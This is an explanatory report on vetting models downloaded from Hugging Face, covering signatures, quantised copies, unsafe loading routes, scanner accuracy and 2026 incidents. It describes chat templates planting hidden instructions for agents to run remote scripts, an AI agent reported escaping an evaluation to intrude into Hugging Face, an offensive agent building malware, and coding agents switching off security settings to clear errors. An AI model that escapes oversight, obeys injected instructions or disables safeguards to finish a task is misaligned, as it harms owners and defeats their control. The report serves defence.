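A recorded hash doesn't help with a first download, because the agent has no earlier value to compare. A hash printed on the model card adds little, since anyone who can replace the files can usually edit the card too. A signature can help if the publisher has made one.

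The main standard is OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS), from the Open Source Security Foundation, an industry group. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes how it works. The publisher's software calculates a hash for every file in the model, including the weights, configuration and tokenizer (the part that splits text into units for the model). It lists these hashes in a manifest, which it signs with a private key. The signature goes in a separate file, so the publisher doesn't have to alter the model.

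*Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), a guide from the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), recommends signing a single list of a model's files instead of signing each file separately. Users then verify one signature for the complete model. If a repository offers the same weights in several formats, users can still check only the files they need.

A signature is useful only if the agent knows whose key made it. Publishers can choose among several ways to establish this.

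Nobody vouches for the owner of a plain key pair, so the user has to get the public key from the publisher by a trustworthy route, such as the company's website. If the publisher has a certificate, an authority vouches that the key belongs to a named organisation. A company can also run its own authority for the models it uses internally.

Sigstore, a signing service for open-source software, lets publishers sign files using an existing account with an identity provider, such as Google or GitHub. It issues a short-lived certificate that ties a temporary key to the publisher's identity, so there is no long-lived key to steal. Sigstore also keeps a public log of signatures, which helps users verify the files, as *Sentry* (2025) explains. An attacker who takes over the publisher's login can still sign a harmful model, but the publisher may notice the signature in the log.

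### How an agent verifies a signature

Suppose the shop owner's agent downloads a model whose publisher signs with Sigstore. The agent gives the verification program the model's folder, the signature file, the identity it expects and the login provider that should have confirmed that identity. The program checks that the signature is valid and came from that identity. It then recalculates the hash of each model file and compares it with the manifest. The check passes only if everything matches.

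The signer's expected identity has to come from outside the repository. If the agent copies it from the model card or signature file, an impostor can sign a model under their own name and pass the check, which would prove only that somebody signed the files. An owner can avoid this by keeping a short list of accepted publishers and their signing identities that the agent can read but not change.

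The agent also needs a rule for models with no signature. If it treats a missing signature as harmless, an attacker can avoid the check by deleting the signature file. CoSAI recommends checking a model straight after download and, ideally, again just before it loads, because something could alter the files in between.

A valid signature doesn't prove that the version is current. An attacker who controls the download could send an older version of the model that has a known fault, along with its genuine signature. The agent can prevent this by also checking the commit or the version number.

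Publishers can also sign claims about a model, such as which data they trained it on or how it scored on a test. The signature makes a claim traceable to the publisher, but no more likely to be true. CoSAI acknowledges this and suggests that users trust a publisher less after finding that it made a false claim.

Passing the checks in this section is not evidence that a model is safe to use. A hash shows only that two files are the same, and a signature shows only who approved them. If a publisher trains a hidden trigger into a model and signs the result, every check will still pass.

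### How many publishers sign their models

Nvidia, Hugging Face's prospective owner, is the clearest case of large-scale signing. Since March 2025, it has used OMS to sign all the models it publishes in its NGC catalogue, according to NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*. OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) reports that Google's model site Kaggle has also integrated the standard. HiddenLayer, which helped develop OMS, describes both sites more cautiously as "actively adopting" it.

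No one seems to have published a count of signed models on the Hugging Face Hub, so the share in 2026 is unknown. Ordinary software gives a rough comparison. *Claimed or Attested?* (2026) examined 5.87 billion code changes and found signatures on 17.59% of them, with security-conscious and high-profile developers over-represented. The share of signed models is probably lower, because programmers have been able to sign code for much longer than model publishers have had OMS.

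For now, an agent that refused every unsigned model would probably have few to choose from on the Hub. A workable rule is to require signatures from publishers known to sign everything, and to rely on account checks, pinned versions and recorded hashes for other publishers.

### Compressed copies and the original's signature

Many people run a quantised copy of a model instead of the files the original developer released. A quantised copy stores each weight with fewer bits so that the model fits on an ordinary computer. A third party often makes the copy, and the developer's signature doesn't cover it.

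In *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, Liu and Tsai (2026) measured how often an outsider could confirm that a converted copy came from its stated original. They examined the 200 most downloaded repositories in the GGUF format, two of which had no usable files. None of the other 198 recorded everything needed to repeat the conversion and get exactly the same file.

Most of the missing information was about the software that did the conversion. For 148 repositories, an outsider could obtain the original weights and any calibration data. But no repository included the compiler and processor settings, which can change the result slightly. The GGUF format has no field for them, so the publishers were not necessarily careless.

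Liu and Tsai tried to recreate the compressed files in four repositories. Using only the published information, they could not reproduce any of the main 4-bit files. When they supplied two missing settings, they reproduced seven of eight files exactly on one common type of processor and five of eight on another. Better records would therefore make it possible to check many copies. For comparison, outsiders can rebuild over 96% of the packages in a recent version of Debian and get identical files.

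The person who makes the copy could sign it, but the signature would prove only who made it. Liu and Tsai point out that someone who secretly alters the weights during compression can also validly sign the altered file. Statistical checks for unusual differences between the copy and the original aren't reliable either. In Liu and Tsai's tests, they caught some tampering but missed a targeted edit.

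Even careful researchers have this problem. *The Entanglement Wall* (2026) recorded the hash of a 4-bit model, which identified the exact file, but could not verify that the model was made from the same version of the original that it was compared with.

An agent that needs a smaller model is better off choosing a compressed version that the original developer published, or downloading the original from a pinned commit and compressing it on the owner's machine. Compressing it locally takes more memory and time, and the result is still only as trustworthy as the original and the conversion software.

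### If the registry itself is compromised

Most of these checks assume that the Hub reports account names, versions and files correctly. A break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 tested that assumption. An AI agent escaped from an OpenAI evaluation and was active in Hugging Face's internal systems from 9 to 13 July, according to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*. It got in through a malicious dataset and stole internal credentials.

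Hugging Face published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on 16 July. The company reported no evidence that anyone had tampered with public models or datasets, and said it had verified that its published software was clean. It still advised users to replace their access tokens.

According to noze's summary of the company's later technical report, the intruder obtained permission to change source code, but Hugging Face's review found no unauthorised changes, and the published packages matched their expected hashes. This matters because a tampered loading library could do harm however carefully the agent had checked the model.

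The evidence for the models is weaker. Hugging Face's disclosure doesn't describe a similar comparison for the millions of models on the site, and a finding of "no evidence of tampering" depends on how thoroughly someone looked. Dubach points out in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that the absence of an unauthorised package does not mean nobody had the access to publish one. There is no good reason to think the intruder altered any models, but a user who wanted to confirm this for a particular model would have needed their own records.

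An attacker with full control of a registry could defeat several checks at once by moving a branch, displaying a false badge or redirecting a trusted name. They might even answer a request for an old commit with different files, and a download program that checks those files only against the registry's own checksums would not detect the substitution.

A hash that the owner recorded earlier and stored elsewhere would expose the change. A publisher's signature would too, if the agent already knew the right identity. CoSAI considers this one of the main benefits of signing, because the user no longer has to trust the site that distributes the model. The benefit disappears if the registry also holds the signing key or is the agent's only source for the publisher's identity.

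A hash recorded on 12 July would have come from a system that the July intruder had already entered, although nobody outside the company knew for another four days. After an incident like this, the owner should compare files with hashes from before the intrusion began, not from before the announcement. If there are none, a copy that another organisation downloaded before the intrusion may help. A mirror site that copies the Hub automatically is less useful because it may have copied any altered files too.

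A business that depends on a model is safest keeping a vetted copy on its own storage, which Unit 42 also recommends for sensitive uses. The shop's agent could then have kept sorting reviews throughout July without contacting the Hub. However, any fault missed during vetting would remain in the stored copy.

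## Loading a model without running its author's code

Loading a model is the first point where its repository can run the publisher's code on the owner's machine, with the same permissions as the program that loads it. Most models don't need any code from their publisher, because Transformers, Hugging Face's main library for loading models, already includes the code for common model families. It needs only the weights and some settings from the repository. But a repository can still run code in four ways.

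### Four routes and their safeguards

Pickle is Python's built-in format for saving objects. A pickle file can include instructions to call functions while Python rebuilds the object, so opening a stranger's file can run the stranger's code. *An Empirical Study of Safetensors' Usage Trends and Developers' Perceptions* (2025) gives the example of a model file that deletes everything on a developer's machine as it loads. PyTorch checkpoints ending in `.bin`, `.pt` or `.pth` usually use pickle. PyTorch has a restricted loader that accepts arrays of numbers and simple values and blocks imports of anything else.

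Remote code is Python that the publisher puts in the repository, usually because Transformers doesn't yet include the model's design. The configuration file, `config.json`, names the Python files, and Transformers downloads and runs them if the user sets `trust_remote_code=True`.

A configuration file can also be unsafe even if it names no Python files. Most of its values only describe the model, such as the number of layers, but a library may act on some of them, for example by fetching an extra component. If the publisher can choose that component, the configuration file can cause code to run. Transformers had a flaw of this kind until March 2026.

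Chat templates use a scripting language called Jinja. Unrestricted Jinja can reach Python's own functions, so a hostile template can run code when a program formats a conversation. Transformers prevents this by rendering templates in a restricted version of Jinja.

| Route | Safe setting | Default since |
|---|---|---|
| Pickle weights | `weights_only=True` in PyTorch | PyTorch 2.6 |
| Remote code | `trust_remote_code=False` in Transformers | The option first appeared |
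| Configuration values | No single setting; keep Transformers up to date and remote code off | Transformers 5.3.0, for the flaw fixed in March 2026 |
| Chat template | Restricted rendering | Built into Transformers; varies in other programs |

PyTorch's `weights_only=True` setting is reliable only in version 2.6 or later. Pluto Security's *One Line. Zero Warnings. Full Compromise* describes a flaw, made public in April 2025, that let a crafted file run code in older versions even when the setting was turned on by hand.

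Other libraries can also switch the protection off. The restricted loader rejects some legitimate models, and *PickleBall* (2025) reports that library maintainers disable it because users want those models to work. Flair, a library for language processing, disables it to load its own models. An agent that calls Flair's loading function doesn't change the PyTorch setting itself and may not detect that Flair has changed it. The agent can avoid this problem by refusing to load pickle weights.

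### What opening each format can do

The table compares four common formats. Any of them can store weights that someone has trained to misbehave, so the last column lists only the other risks.

| Format | What opening the file can do | What risk remains |
|---|---|---|
| Pickle-based PyTorch | Run any code, unless the restricted loader is on | Flaws in the restricted loader, and libraries that turn it off |
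| safetensors | Read the weights and a header | Other files in the repository |
| GGUF | Read the weights, settings and often a chat template | The template, if a program renders it without restrictions; bugs in the program that reads the file |
| ONNX | Read the weights and a list of calculations made from standard operations | Bugs in the program that reads the file; non-standard operations that need extra software |

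A format that stores only data is safer than pickle, but it doesn't guarantee safe loading. *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues, 2025) reports six previously unknown flaws in libraries that advertise secure ways to share complete models. Each flaw let a model file run any code. Some were in the "safe mode" of Keras, a library whose files describe a model's structure as plain data.

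A library that rebuilds a complete model from a file has to create whatever parts the file lists, and an attacker may be able to list something harmful. A safetensors file lists no parts to build, so it gives an attacker much less opportunity to do this. By contrast, the SavedModel format of Google's TensorFlow library can run arbitrary code by design, although it doesn't use pickle.

Digregorio and colleagues also surveyed practitioners and found that security claims in a library's documentation strongly affect how safe people feel. Agents read the same documentation, so an owner shouldn't accept an agent's statement that it used safe mode as proof that none of the model author's code ran.

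### Safe weights in an unsafe repository

A safetensors file cannot contain code, so a model with an unusual design still needs Python files to define it. A repository can combine safe weights with a Python file that steals passwords, but the `safetensors` tag in the agent's search results describes only the weights.

The same applies to the configuration, the chat template and any setup script the model card recommends. An adapter stored as safetensors may also need a base model that is available only as pickle.

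### How common remote code is

*An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution in Machine Learning Model Hosting* (Siddiq, Romel and colleagues, January 2026) counted models with custom loading code on five registries. On Hugging Face, 36,697 of 2,107,935 repositories (1.74%) had such code. The share was 3.20% on OpenCSG and 4.65% on ModelScope, two other general registries. PyTorch Hub and OpenMMLab have only 42 repositories between them, and all rely on custom code.

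The Hugging Face count is approximate because it includes any repository with a `custom_code` tag or a Python file with one of several typical names, and some of those models may load without the file. Even so, an agent that refuses remote code can still choose from about 98% of the Hub.

Refusing to run custom code rules out more models for some tasks than for others. Text generation accounts for 64.4% of the models with custom code on Hugging Face, so an agent looking for a chatbot will probably encounter such code more often than one looking for a review classifier. The number of new repositories with custom code also rose from dozens a month in late 2022 to a peak of 4,898 in April 2025.

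Siddiq and colleagues then used static analysis, which inspects code without running it, to look for weaknesses. They first traced which Python files could run during loading, which narrowed the set from 128,487 files to 67,009 across all five registries. They scanned those files with three programs that find weak code and with YARA, which looks for known signs of malware. The results for Hugging Face follow.

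| Program | Repositories flagged, of 36,697 | Most common finding |
|---|---|---|
| Bandit | 2,824 (7.7%) | `assert` statements, 78% of findings |
| Semgrep | 1,691 (4.6%) | Unsafe loading of data, 65% of the weaknesses it classified |
| CodeQL | 1,894 (5.2%) | Possible timing attacks, 98% of findings |
| YARA | 2,562 (7.0%) | The signature of a 3D graphics format, 83% of findings |

These percentages are a poor guide to how many repositories are dangerous. An `assert` statement just stops a program when an assumption is false. A timing attack works out a secret from how long a comparison takes, which is rarely a concern in code that builds a model. CodeQL may have raised so many timing-attack alerts because language-model code is full of variables named "token", a word that also means a login secret. YARA's matches were mostly file types and checks for virtual machines, and the researchers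 found no clear evidence of malware in them.

Two less frequent findings are more useful to someone reviewing a model. Semgrep found 494 uses of `eval`, a Python function that runs text as code, which makes it hard to tell what a file will do by reading it. Bandit found 3,803 places where code downloads files from the Hub unsafely, typically without pinning a version. Even if an agent pins a repository to one commit, code in that commit can fetch files that change later.

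### What developers misunderstand about the setting

The same study examined 612 online discussions about remote code, most of them on GitHub. Many developers believed that `trust_remote_code=True` only gives permission to load metadata. Others confused it with pinning, and thought that choosing a version also enabled the code or that enabling the code also chose a version. Some assumed that the setting works the same way for every model and library.

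Developers reported unclear error messages, and some couldn't work out where to put the setting that allows remote code because certain loading functions don't pass it on. Many posts treat the setting only as an obstacle to getting a model working. Hugging Face shows a prominent warning about remote code on its site, but the sample code on model cards usually turns the setting on without a warning, so an agent that copies the sample also allows remote code.

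The 612 posts came from people who had a problem or a question, so they can't show how common each mistake is among all developers.

### Whether agents switch remote code on

No one seems to have published a count of how often coding agents enable remote code to get past an error. The nearest evidence is in *When Developer Aid Becomes Security Debt* (Kozak, Zilouchian Moghaddam and Sivaraman, 2025), which tested an agent on 93 software setup tasks with five language models and no security guidance beyond the agent's normal instructions. On average, 21% of runs included at least one insecure step, ranging from 16% with GPT-4o to 27% with Claude 4 Sonnet.

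Enabling remote code would fall under one of the study's categories, disabling a security mechanism to get past an obstacle. Such steps were uncommon, making up about four of Claude 4 Sonnet's 73 insecure steps. About five others ran downloaded code without checking it, and most of the rest exposed passwords or other sensitive information.

The true rates may have been higher, because the automatic detector found only 11 of 18 insecure steps that people had labelled. All five models are also at least a year and a half old, and current ones may behave differently.

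Existing code also influences agents. *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* (2026) tested recent models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, and found that every one wrote less secure code for the same task when the surrounding code was insecure. Telling the agents to be careful about existing code reduced the effect but didn't remove it. If an organization's older scripts set `trust_remote_code=True`, an agent may well add the setting to a new script without first encountering an error.

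How often agents follow Transformers' advice to enable remote code is an open question. Bagmar and Saraf's tests offer some evidence that they might not, since agents in those tests never installed a package just because an error message recommended it. But those agents had reason to distrust the message, whereas agents have good reason to trust the Transformers library.

When Kozak and colleagues added security reminders, agents corrected about 65% of the insecure steps, and immediate feedback on a particular step raised this to 70%. GPT-4.1 did far better than the other models, at nearly 97%. Because remote code is a single yes-or-no setting, an owner can block it more dependably with a program that refuses to run any loading command that enables it.

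### The fake models of 24 November 2026

In November 2026 an attacker used an AI agent to publish malicious models. The security company JFrog discovered the campaign, and ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026) summarises JFrog's findings. On 24 November a new Hugging Face account published what looked like a fine-tuned version of a small Llama model. The files contained a program for stealing credentials instead of model weights.

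The program collected passwords and access keys from the machine that loaded the model and uploaded them to a Hugging Face repository the attacker controlled. A company that allows its servers to exchange any traffic with Hugging Face would have had trouble noticing the upload.

The program first ran on the attacker's own machine, fourteen seconds after the upload and apparently as a test. It published that machine's secrets, including an OpenAI key, a database password and a list of tasks. From these, JFrog concluded with high confidence that an offensive hacking agent called ARTEX, running on GPT-5.4, had built, uploaded and tested the model. Nobody has identified the person directing the agent.

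The attacker had prepared three routes for the theft. ThreatRoundup reports which settings stopped each one.

| Route in the first model | Result with current software |
|---|---|
| Python files named in the configuration | Ran if the user allowed remote code |
| Two pickle files | PyTorch 2.6 or later blocked them by default |
| Chat template | Transformers blocked it; servers that use plain Jinja did not |

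Someone who kept the default settings in current versions of both libraries would therefore have been safe from all three. A user who set `trust_remote_code=True` would have lost their credentials before the library read any weights, even with the latest version of PyTorch.

Five hours later the same account, under a new name, published another model. It had no weights, so there was no pickle file to block, and Hugging Face displayed no warning. It seemed to target a particular platform for serving models. Checking the file list would have exposed it, because a language model can't work without a weight file. An agent that skipped this check and allowed remote code would probably have had its owner's keys stolen, then seen loading fail, assumed the upload was broken and moved on to the next candidate.

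Hugging Face disabled all 13 of the attacker's repositories the same day. Most were tests or storage for stolen data. JFrog found no data from outside victims in the two storage repositories, so no outside victims are known.

### The Transformers flaw disclosed in June 2026

The November attack failed against the default settings, but those settings had a gap for about six months. On 4 June 2026, the company Pluto Security disclosed a flaw in Transformers that let a model run code even with `trust_remote_code=False` (SiliconANGLE, *Critical Hugging Face Transformers flaw ran attacker code on a routine model*, 2026).

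The flaw involved kernels, small programs that speed up a model's calculations on a graphics processor. Transformers can download kernels from the Hub. When the library read a model's configuration, it copied every value into its own internal settings, including a private setting that selects a kernel. A publisher could set that value to their own repository, and the library would download and run the Python package there without asking or warning the user.

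The hostile code was in a different repository from the model. An agent could have listed the model's files, found only safetensors weights and ordinary text files, pinned the commit, and still run that code.

According to Pluto Security, the flaw affected Transformers versions 4.56.0 (released on 29 August 2025) to 5.2.x, and only on machines that also had the optional `kernels` package. Spain's national cybersecurity institute gives a wider range, all versions before 5.3.0, in its record *CVE-2026-4372* (2026). Pluto's range is probably right, because Pluto identifies the change that introduced the flaw. Version 5.3.0 fixed the flaw on 4 March 2026, so upgrading to that version or later is enough in either case.

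Pluto counted about 232 million downloads of the affected versions while the flaw was open. The flaw affected only installations that also had the `kernels` package, so that package's roughly 1.7 million downloads in the same period are a better guide to how many were exposed. This requirement reduced the risk by excluding most installations. Pluto argues that it concentrated the risk without reducing it, since `kernels` is common on powerful company servers. Those servers are attractive targets, but a shop owner's laptop with a basic copy of Transformers was probably safe. Pluto describes no real attack that used the flaw.

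With the fix, Transformers ignores the private kernel setting, and a similar one, when they appear in a downloaded configuration. It also requires permission for remote code before it loads a kernel from outside Hugging Face's official collection. Pluto would prefer a list of permitted settings to a list of forbidden ones, because the library's developers may not foresee the next dangerous setting.

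OSV's *CVE-2026-5241* (2026), an entry in a public database of software flaws, describes another example in Transformers 5.2.0. The configuration of a malicious LightGlue model, a type that matches points between two images, could override the user's refusal to run remote code.

Many users were slow to upgrade, partly because the fix got little publicity. The March release notes mentioned a security fix in one line among routine changes, and the official entry in the public catalogue of flaws appeared 81 days later. Nearly three months after the fix, affected versions still made up about 23% of weekly installations. Agents may do no better, since none of those in Bagmar and Saraf's tests objected to a package version with a published flaw. The owner should therefore set the minimum versions of PyTorch and Transformers instead of leaving the choice to the agent.

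### The order of work

An agent can make most of the necessary checks before it downloads any weights.

1. List the repository's files at the pinned commit. Reject the model if it has no weights or offers them only as pickle, and treat Python files as a warning.
2. Read `config.json` as text, without loading the model. A field called `auto_map` means that the publisher has supplied code for the model.
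3. Download only the weights in a safe format and the text files the model needs. Many older repositories offer the same weights as both pickle and safetensors, and the agent can leave the pickle copy behind.
4. Load the model with current versions of the libraries and state the safe settings explicitly. In Transformers, these are `trust_remote_code=False` and `use_safetensors=True`, which prevents the library from falling back to pickle weights.
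5. If loading fails, stop and report the error without changing the settings.

An ordinary program can do the first two steps, which is safer than asking a language model to judge the files. Pluto Security also suggests rejecting configurations with unexpected private fields, whose names begin with an underscore. Many legitimate configurations contain private fields, so the program needs a list of the permitted ones.

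The last step is the hardest for an agent because it conflicts with finishing the task. When Transformers refuses to run a repository's code, or PyTorch's restricted loader rejects a file, the error message names the option that would override this. Both messages include a warning, but an agent trying to get a model working can easily read them as repair instructions.

An agent usually has better options than running the publisher's code. The next model on the shortlist may load without it, and a job like sorting reviews has plenty of candidates. A newer version of Transformers may include the model's design, making the publisher's code unnecessary. The original developer may also offer a safetensors version. Converting a pickle file to safetensors carries the same risk as loading it, because the conversion program has to open the pickle file first, so the conversion should be done on an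 isolated machine.

Sometimes the owner will want a particular model that needs its publisher's code. ThreatRoundup advises reading the Python files first and pinning the commit. There should be few files to read, since the repositories in Siddiq and colleagues' study averaged only about one and a half that could run during loading. The reviewer should look especially for code that downloads something else or runs text as code. If the configuration refers to code in another repository, that repository needs its own review and pin.

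## Scanning files, and what a clean scan proves

A scanner reads a file and looks for dangerous content without running it. Hugging Face scans what people upload, so by the time an agent considers a model, several scanners may already have reported results for its files. An agent can check these results with almost no effort, but it can easily take "safe" to mean more than the scans showed.

### What each scanner looks for

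According to Hugging Face's *Malware Scanning*, the Hub runs every file through ClamAV, an open-source antivirus program, each time a publisher changes a repository. The network company Cisco supplies an updated version of ClamAV. The Hub also lists the functions each pickle file would import, as Hugging Face's *Pickle Scanning* explains, and checks them with PickleScan. The security companies Protect AI and JFrog run their own scanners on the Hub's models. Since October 2025, file pages have also shown results from VirusTotal (2025), a service that combines the verdicts of many antivirus programs.

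| Scanner | What it looks for | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| ClamAV | Known malware in any kind of file | Misses new malware, and skips very large files |
| PickleScan | Risky functions that a pickle file would import | Can't tell what the file uses them for |
| Protect AI's Guardian | Known types of threat in model files | Flags any ability to run code, harmless or not |
| JFrog's scanner | Code that runs during loading, and signs that it is malicious | Covers nine types of model file |
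| VirusTotal | Files that antivirus programs recognise as harmful | Depends on what those programs recognise |

KIberblick's *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face* (2026) reports that, according to Hugging Face's documentation, the site's ClamAV virus scan covers only files under 2 gigabytes. A user in the forum thread *ClamAV* also noted that the program itself can't scan anything larger. The weights of a language model with a few billion parameters often exceed that size, so a clean scan may cover the small files in a repository but not the model.

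No file scanner can tell whether someone has trained the weights to misbehave.

### How results reach a person and a program

On the website, a repository's file list shows a badge beside each scanned file, and a warning message if any file looks unsafe. A file with no badge may be waiting for a scan, or the scan may have failed. Scanning can take a few minutes, so an agent may load a new upload before its scan finishes.

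An agent normally doesn't see scan results, which aren't among the eight values that the `hf` tool lists for each repository. In the forum thread *Is there any way to get model scan results*, someone who downloads models from the command line asked how to see the results before downloading. The reply suggested the `expand` option, which adds them to the list of files. It is off by default because it makes more work for the server, which then returns 50 files at a time instead of 1,000. Most models have fewer than 50 files, so an agent loses very little by using it.

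Hugging Face usually flags a suspicious file without blocking the download. A reply in the thread *About unsafe file on hugging face* describes the "unsafe" mark as just a warning to users and the repository's owner. Hugging Face advises the owner to remove the file, but a malicious owner will ignore that advice. The company disables repositories after researchers report them, as it did with the fake OpenAI model in May 2026.

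Customers who want automatic blocking have to add it themselves. JFrog sells a proxy, a server between a company's machines and the internet, that blocks high-risk models. Protect AI also offers blocking to paying customers. The shop owner from the earlier examples probably has neither, but a short program could request the scan results and download only the files that scanned clean.

Agents can also scan files after they arrive. In April 2026 VirusTotal (2026) presented a tool for the OpenClaw assistant. The tool monitors the folders an agent uses, scans new files, and can quarantine known malware and block suspicious programs. For instruction files, such as skills, it sends VirusTotal only a hash by default. This keeps private prompts on the owner's machine, but a hash lookup can recognise only files VirusTotal already has on record.

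### How often the verdicts are wrong

In 2025, with Hugging Face's permission, Digregorio and colleagues uploaded seven files built to open a command line on the victim's machine, along with four harmless ones. The Hub labelled four of the seven malicious files "Unsafe" and two "Safe". The seventh stayed in a queue and never received an overall label, even after a second upload. The Hub also labelled two of the four harmless files "Unsafe".

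None of the scanners supported the format of the two malicious files that the Hub labeled safe. Some reported no issue, and others reported that the file was not a model or not a pickle. The Hub then gave both files the same label as a file that has passed a real check.

The overall label is the most severe verdict from any scanner. This helps when one scanner finds something the others miss, but it also passes on every scanner's false alarms. JFrog advertises that its method eliminates 96% of the false positives on the Hub, yet its scanner was among those that flagged the two harmless files.

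In *DITTO*, Qin, Li and colleagues (2026) examined a much larger set of verdicts. They searched 10,023 popular repositories created between July 2025 and June 2026 and collected pickle files from the 9.3% that contained them.

| Hub's verdict | Pickle files |
|---|---|
| Safe | 5,840 |
| Caution | 2,998 |
| Unsafe | 21 |
| No valid result | 685 |

The researchers inspected all 21 "unsafe" files by hand and found nothing malicious. Most were object-detection models, which use a function that attackers can also use. The 685 files without a valid result turned out to be harmless too. One of them came from IBM and had 2.6 million downloads a month, so even a widely used model can lack a valid result.

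When Qin and colleagues ran PickleScan themselves, it wrongly flagged 177 of 697 harmless files, or about 25%. Nearly all of these were files that the Hub had failed to scan, so the rate for ordinary files may differ. The researchers also built their own scanner, DITTO, which uses a language model to judge why a file uses each risky function. On a benchmark they assembled themselves, DITTO caught all 92 malicious files and wrongly flagged 0.7% of the 959 harmless ones. It may do worse on attacks that are not in the benchmark.

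Programs can also treat an unfinished scan as a clean one. *Beyond F1* (Lan, Pandurangan and colleagues, 2026) tested three open-source scanners on artificial pickle and PyTorch files. Counting variants of the same file as one case, there were 70 malicious and 65 harmless cases.

| Scanner | Malicious cases caught, of 70 | Harmless cases wrongly flagged, of 65 | Cases without a verdict, of 135 |
|---|---|---|---|
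| ModelAudit | 70 | 60 | 0 |
| Fickling | 60 | 50 | 25 |
| ModelScan | 22 | 0 | 68 |

ModelScan's accuracy score was perfect because every verdict it reached was correct. But it failed to finish on 48 of the 70 malicious cases, and a program that treated "no alert" as "clean" would have accepted all 48. ModelAudit caught every malicious case but also flagged nearly every harmless one. The harmless cases used custom methods of saving data that cautious scanners flag by default, so its false-alarm rate on ordinary models is probably lower. The three scanners together caught no more attacks than ModelAudit alone, and combining them removed none of its false alarms.

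For pickle files, a restricted loader is more reliable than a scanner. In the *PickleBall* experiments, ModelScan classified nine malicious models as harmless. PyTorch's restricted loader blocked every malicious model. It also blocked 95 harmless ones, which is inconvenient but safe.

In 2025, researchers found two models with malicious code that had evaded the Hub's scanners, according to heise online's *Hugging Face*.

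### Why counts of malicious models differ so much

Three large scans of the Hub have produced totals of 91, 352,000 and 5.

*Models Are Codes* (Zhao, Hou and colleagues, 2024) reports on a scanner called MalHug, which ran for over three months on a copy of the Hub at Ant Group, a Chinese financial technology company. MalHug traced what suspicious code would do, and researchers reviewed the results by hand. They classified 91 models as malicious, although some were demonstrations by other researchers that posed no direct harm. A simpler first filter also found 3,775 uses of one common Python function in models, but the researchers found no malicious uses among them.

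Protect AI's *4M Models Scanned* gives the second total, 352,000 "unsafe/suspicious" issues found in 51,700 models by 1 April 2025. The company counts any ability to run code as a risk, whatever the publisher intended. These models therefore deserve a closer look, but the number of attacks among them is unknown.

The Next Web (2026) wrote in May that the problem of malicious models "has scaled" and cited the total of 352,000 issues as evidence. A single cumulative total can't show a trend, and this one was already 13 months old. The article also refers to more than four million models, but Protect AI's figure was 4.47 million model versions in 1.41 million repositories.

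The most recent count of malicious models comes from the security project Malspark. *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* (Düzgün, 2026) reports a scan of all 3,273,389 public model repositories on 26 November 2026. The scan found five malicious repositories, which had been downloaded 2,428 times in total by the next day.

| Scan | What it examined | What it counted | Approximate share |
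|---|---|---|---|
| MalHug, 2024 | 705,991 models | 91 malicious models, including demonstrations | 1 in 7,800 |
| Protect AI, to April 2025 | 1.41 million repositories | 51,700 models with at least one issue | 1 in 27 |
| Malspark, 26 November 2026 | 3,273,389 repositories | 5 malicious repositories | 1 in 655,000 |

Different definitions explain most of the gap between Protect AI's total and the other two. The gap between MalHug and Malspark comes more from what each scan looked for and when. MalHug looked for harmful code in pickle and Keras files, and its findings dated from March 2022 to June 2024. Malspark looked for harmful chat templates and for programs hidden in GGUF files, and counted only what was online on one day. Hugging Face had disabled the 24 November attacker's 13 repositories two days before the count, so Malspark did not include them.

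The fall from 91 to 5 is no evidence that the Hub has become safer, because 5 is a minimum count for one family of attacks on one day.

### The malicious GGUF models of November 2026

Two accounts had published the five repositories that Malspark found. All five advertised language models with their safety restrictions removed.

In three of them, the chat template checked the user's message for a common phrase. If the phrase appeared, the template added an instruction, invisible in the chat window, telling any agent with command-line access to fetch a script from the internet and run it. The attack could work only if the model obeyed and the agent had permission to run commands. Düzgün couldn't recover the script, so its purpose is unknown.

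The other two repositories had a Windows program hidden inside the model file. It could steal passwords and control the computer. The template included an instruction for the model to begin every answer with a command that would start this program if somebody ran it. Loading the model did not start the program by itself.

Antivirus programs and pickle scanners raised no alert on these two repositories while they were online, according to ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026). The lack of alerts on the templates is unsurprising, because pickle scanners look for risky imports in pickle files and antivirus programs look for known malware. Neither checks whether an English or French sentence in a template is a harmful instruction.

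The publisher uploaded the two models on 22 and 24 November with clean templates, then replaced both templates with harmful ones on 26 November. Even a careful reviewer who read the templates on 25 November would have correctly judged them harmless. An agent pinned to the earlier version would never have received the harmful template, but its copy of the file would still have contained the hidden program.

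The figure of more than 2,400 victims in Düzgün's headline is the download count. Nobody knows how many computers the attackers infected, if any.

KIberblick confirmed that Hugging Face had disabled all five repositories by 29 November. On the same day, KIberblick found one of the malicious files on Ollama, another model registry, where the page showed 173 downloads. The file's SHA-256 hash matched the one Malspark had published. An owner who keeps hashes of downloaded models can compare them with published hashes to find known malicious files, even renamed ones.

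The shop's review classifier would be poorly suited to this kind of attack because it returns only a label. The danger is much greater when the owner runs an agent on a downloaded language model, or lets an agent act on text that such a model writes.

Malspark also released a free tool that checks GGUF files for these tricks. KIberblick had not tested it and recommended reading its code and running it in isolation, since its repository was only two days old. A scanner is also third-party software, so an agent that installs one should check it like any other package.

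### Why most alerts are false when attacks are rare

A scanner that caught all five of Malspark's malicious repositories and wrongly flagged only 0.1% of the rest would raise about 3,273 false alarms. Only 5 of its 3,278 alerts, or about 0.15%, would be real.

The general formula is:

share of alerts that are real = (p × d) / (p × d + (1 − p) × f)

Here p is the share of repositories that are malicious, d is the share of those that the scanner catches, and f is the share of harmless repositories that it wrongly flags. When p is tiny, false alarms far outnumber real alerts. The scanner in the example already catches every attack, so only a lower false-alarm rate can raise the share of alerts that are real. A rate of 0.01% would raise that share to 1.5%. At DITTO's rate of 0.7%, a scan of the whole Hub would produce about 22,900 false alarms.

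Malicious repositories are so rare that a scanner's overall accuracy is nearly meaningless. A program that labeled every repository clean would be right more than 99.999% of the time without detecting any malicious ones.

### Why an agent's risk differs from the average

A repository picked at random from the whole Hub had about a 1 in 655,000 chance of being one of the five. Agents don't pick at random, so their odds depend on what they search for.

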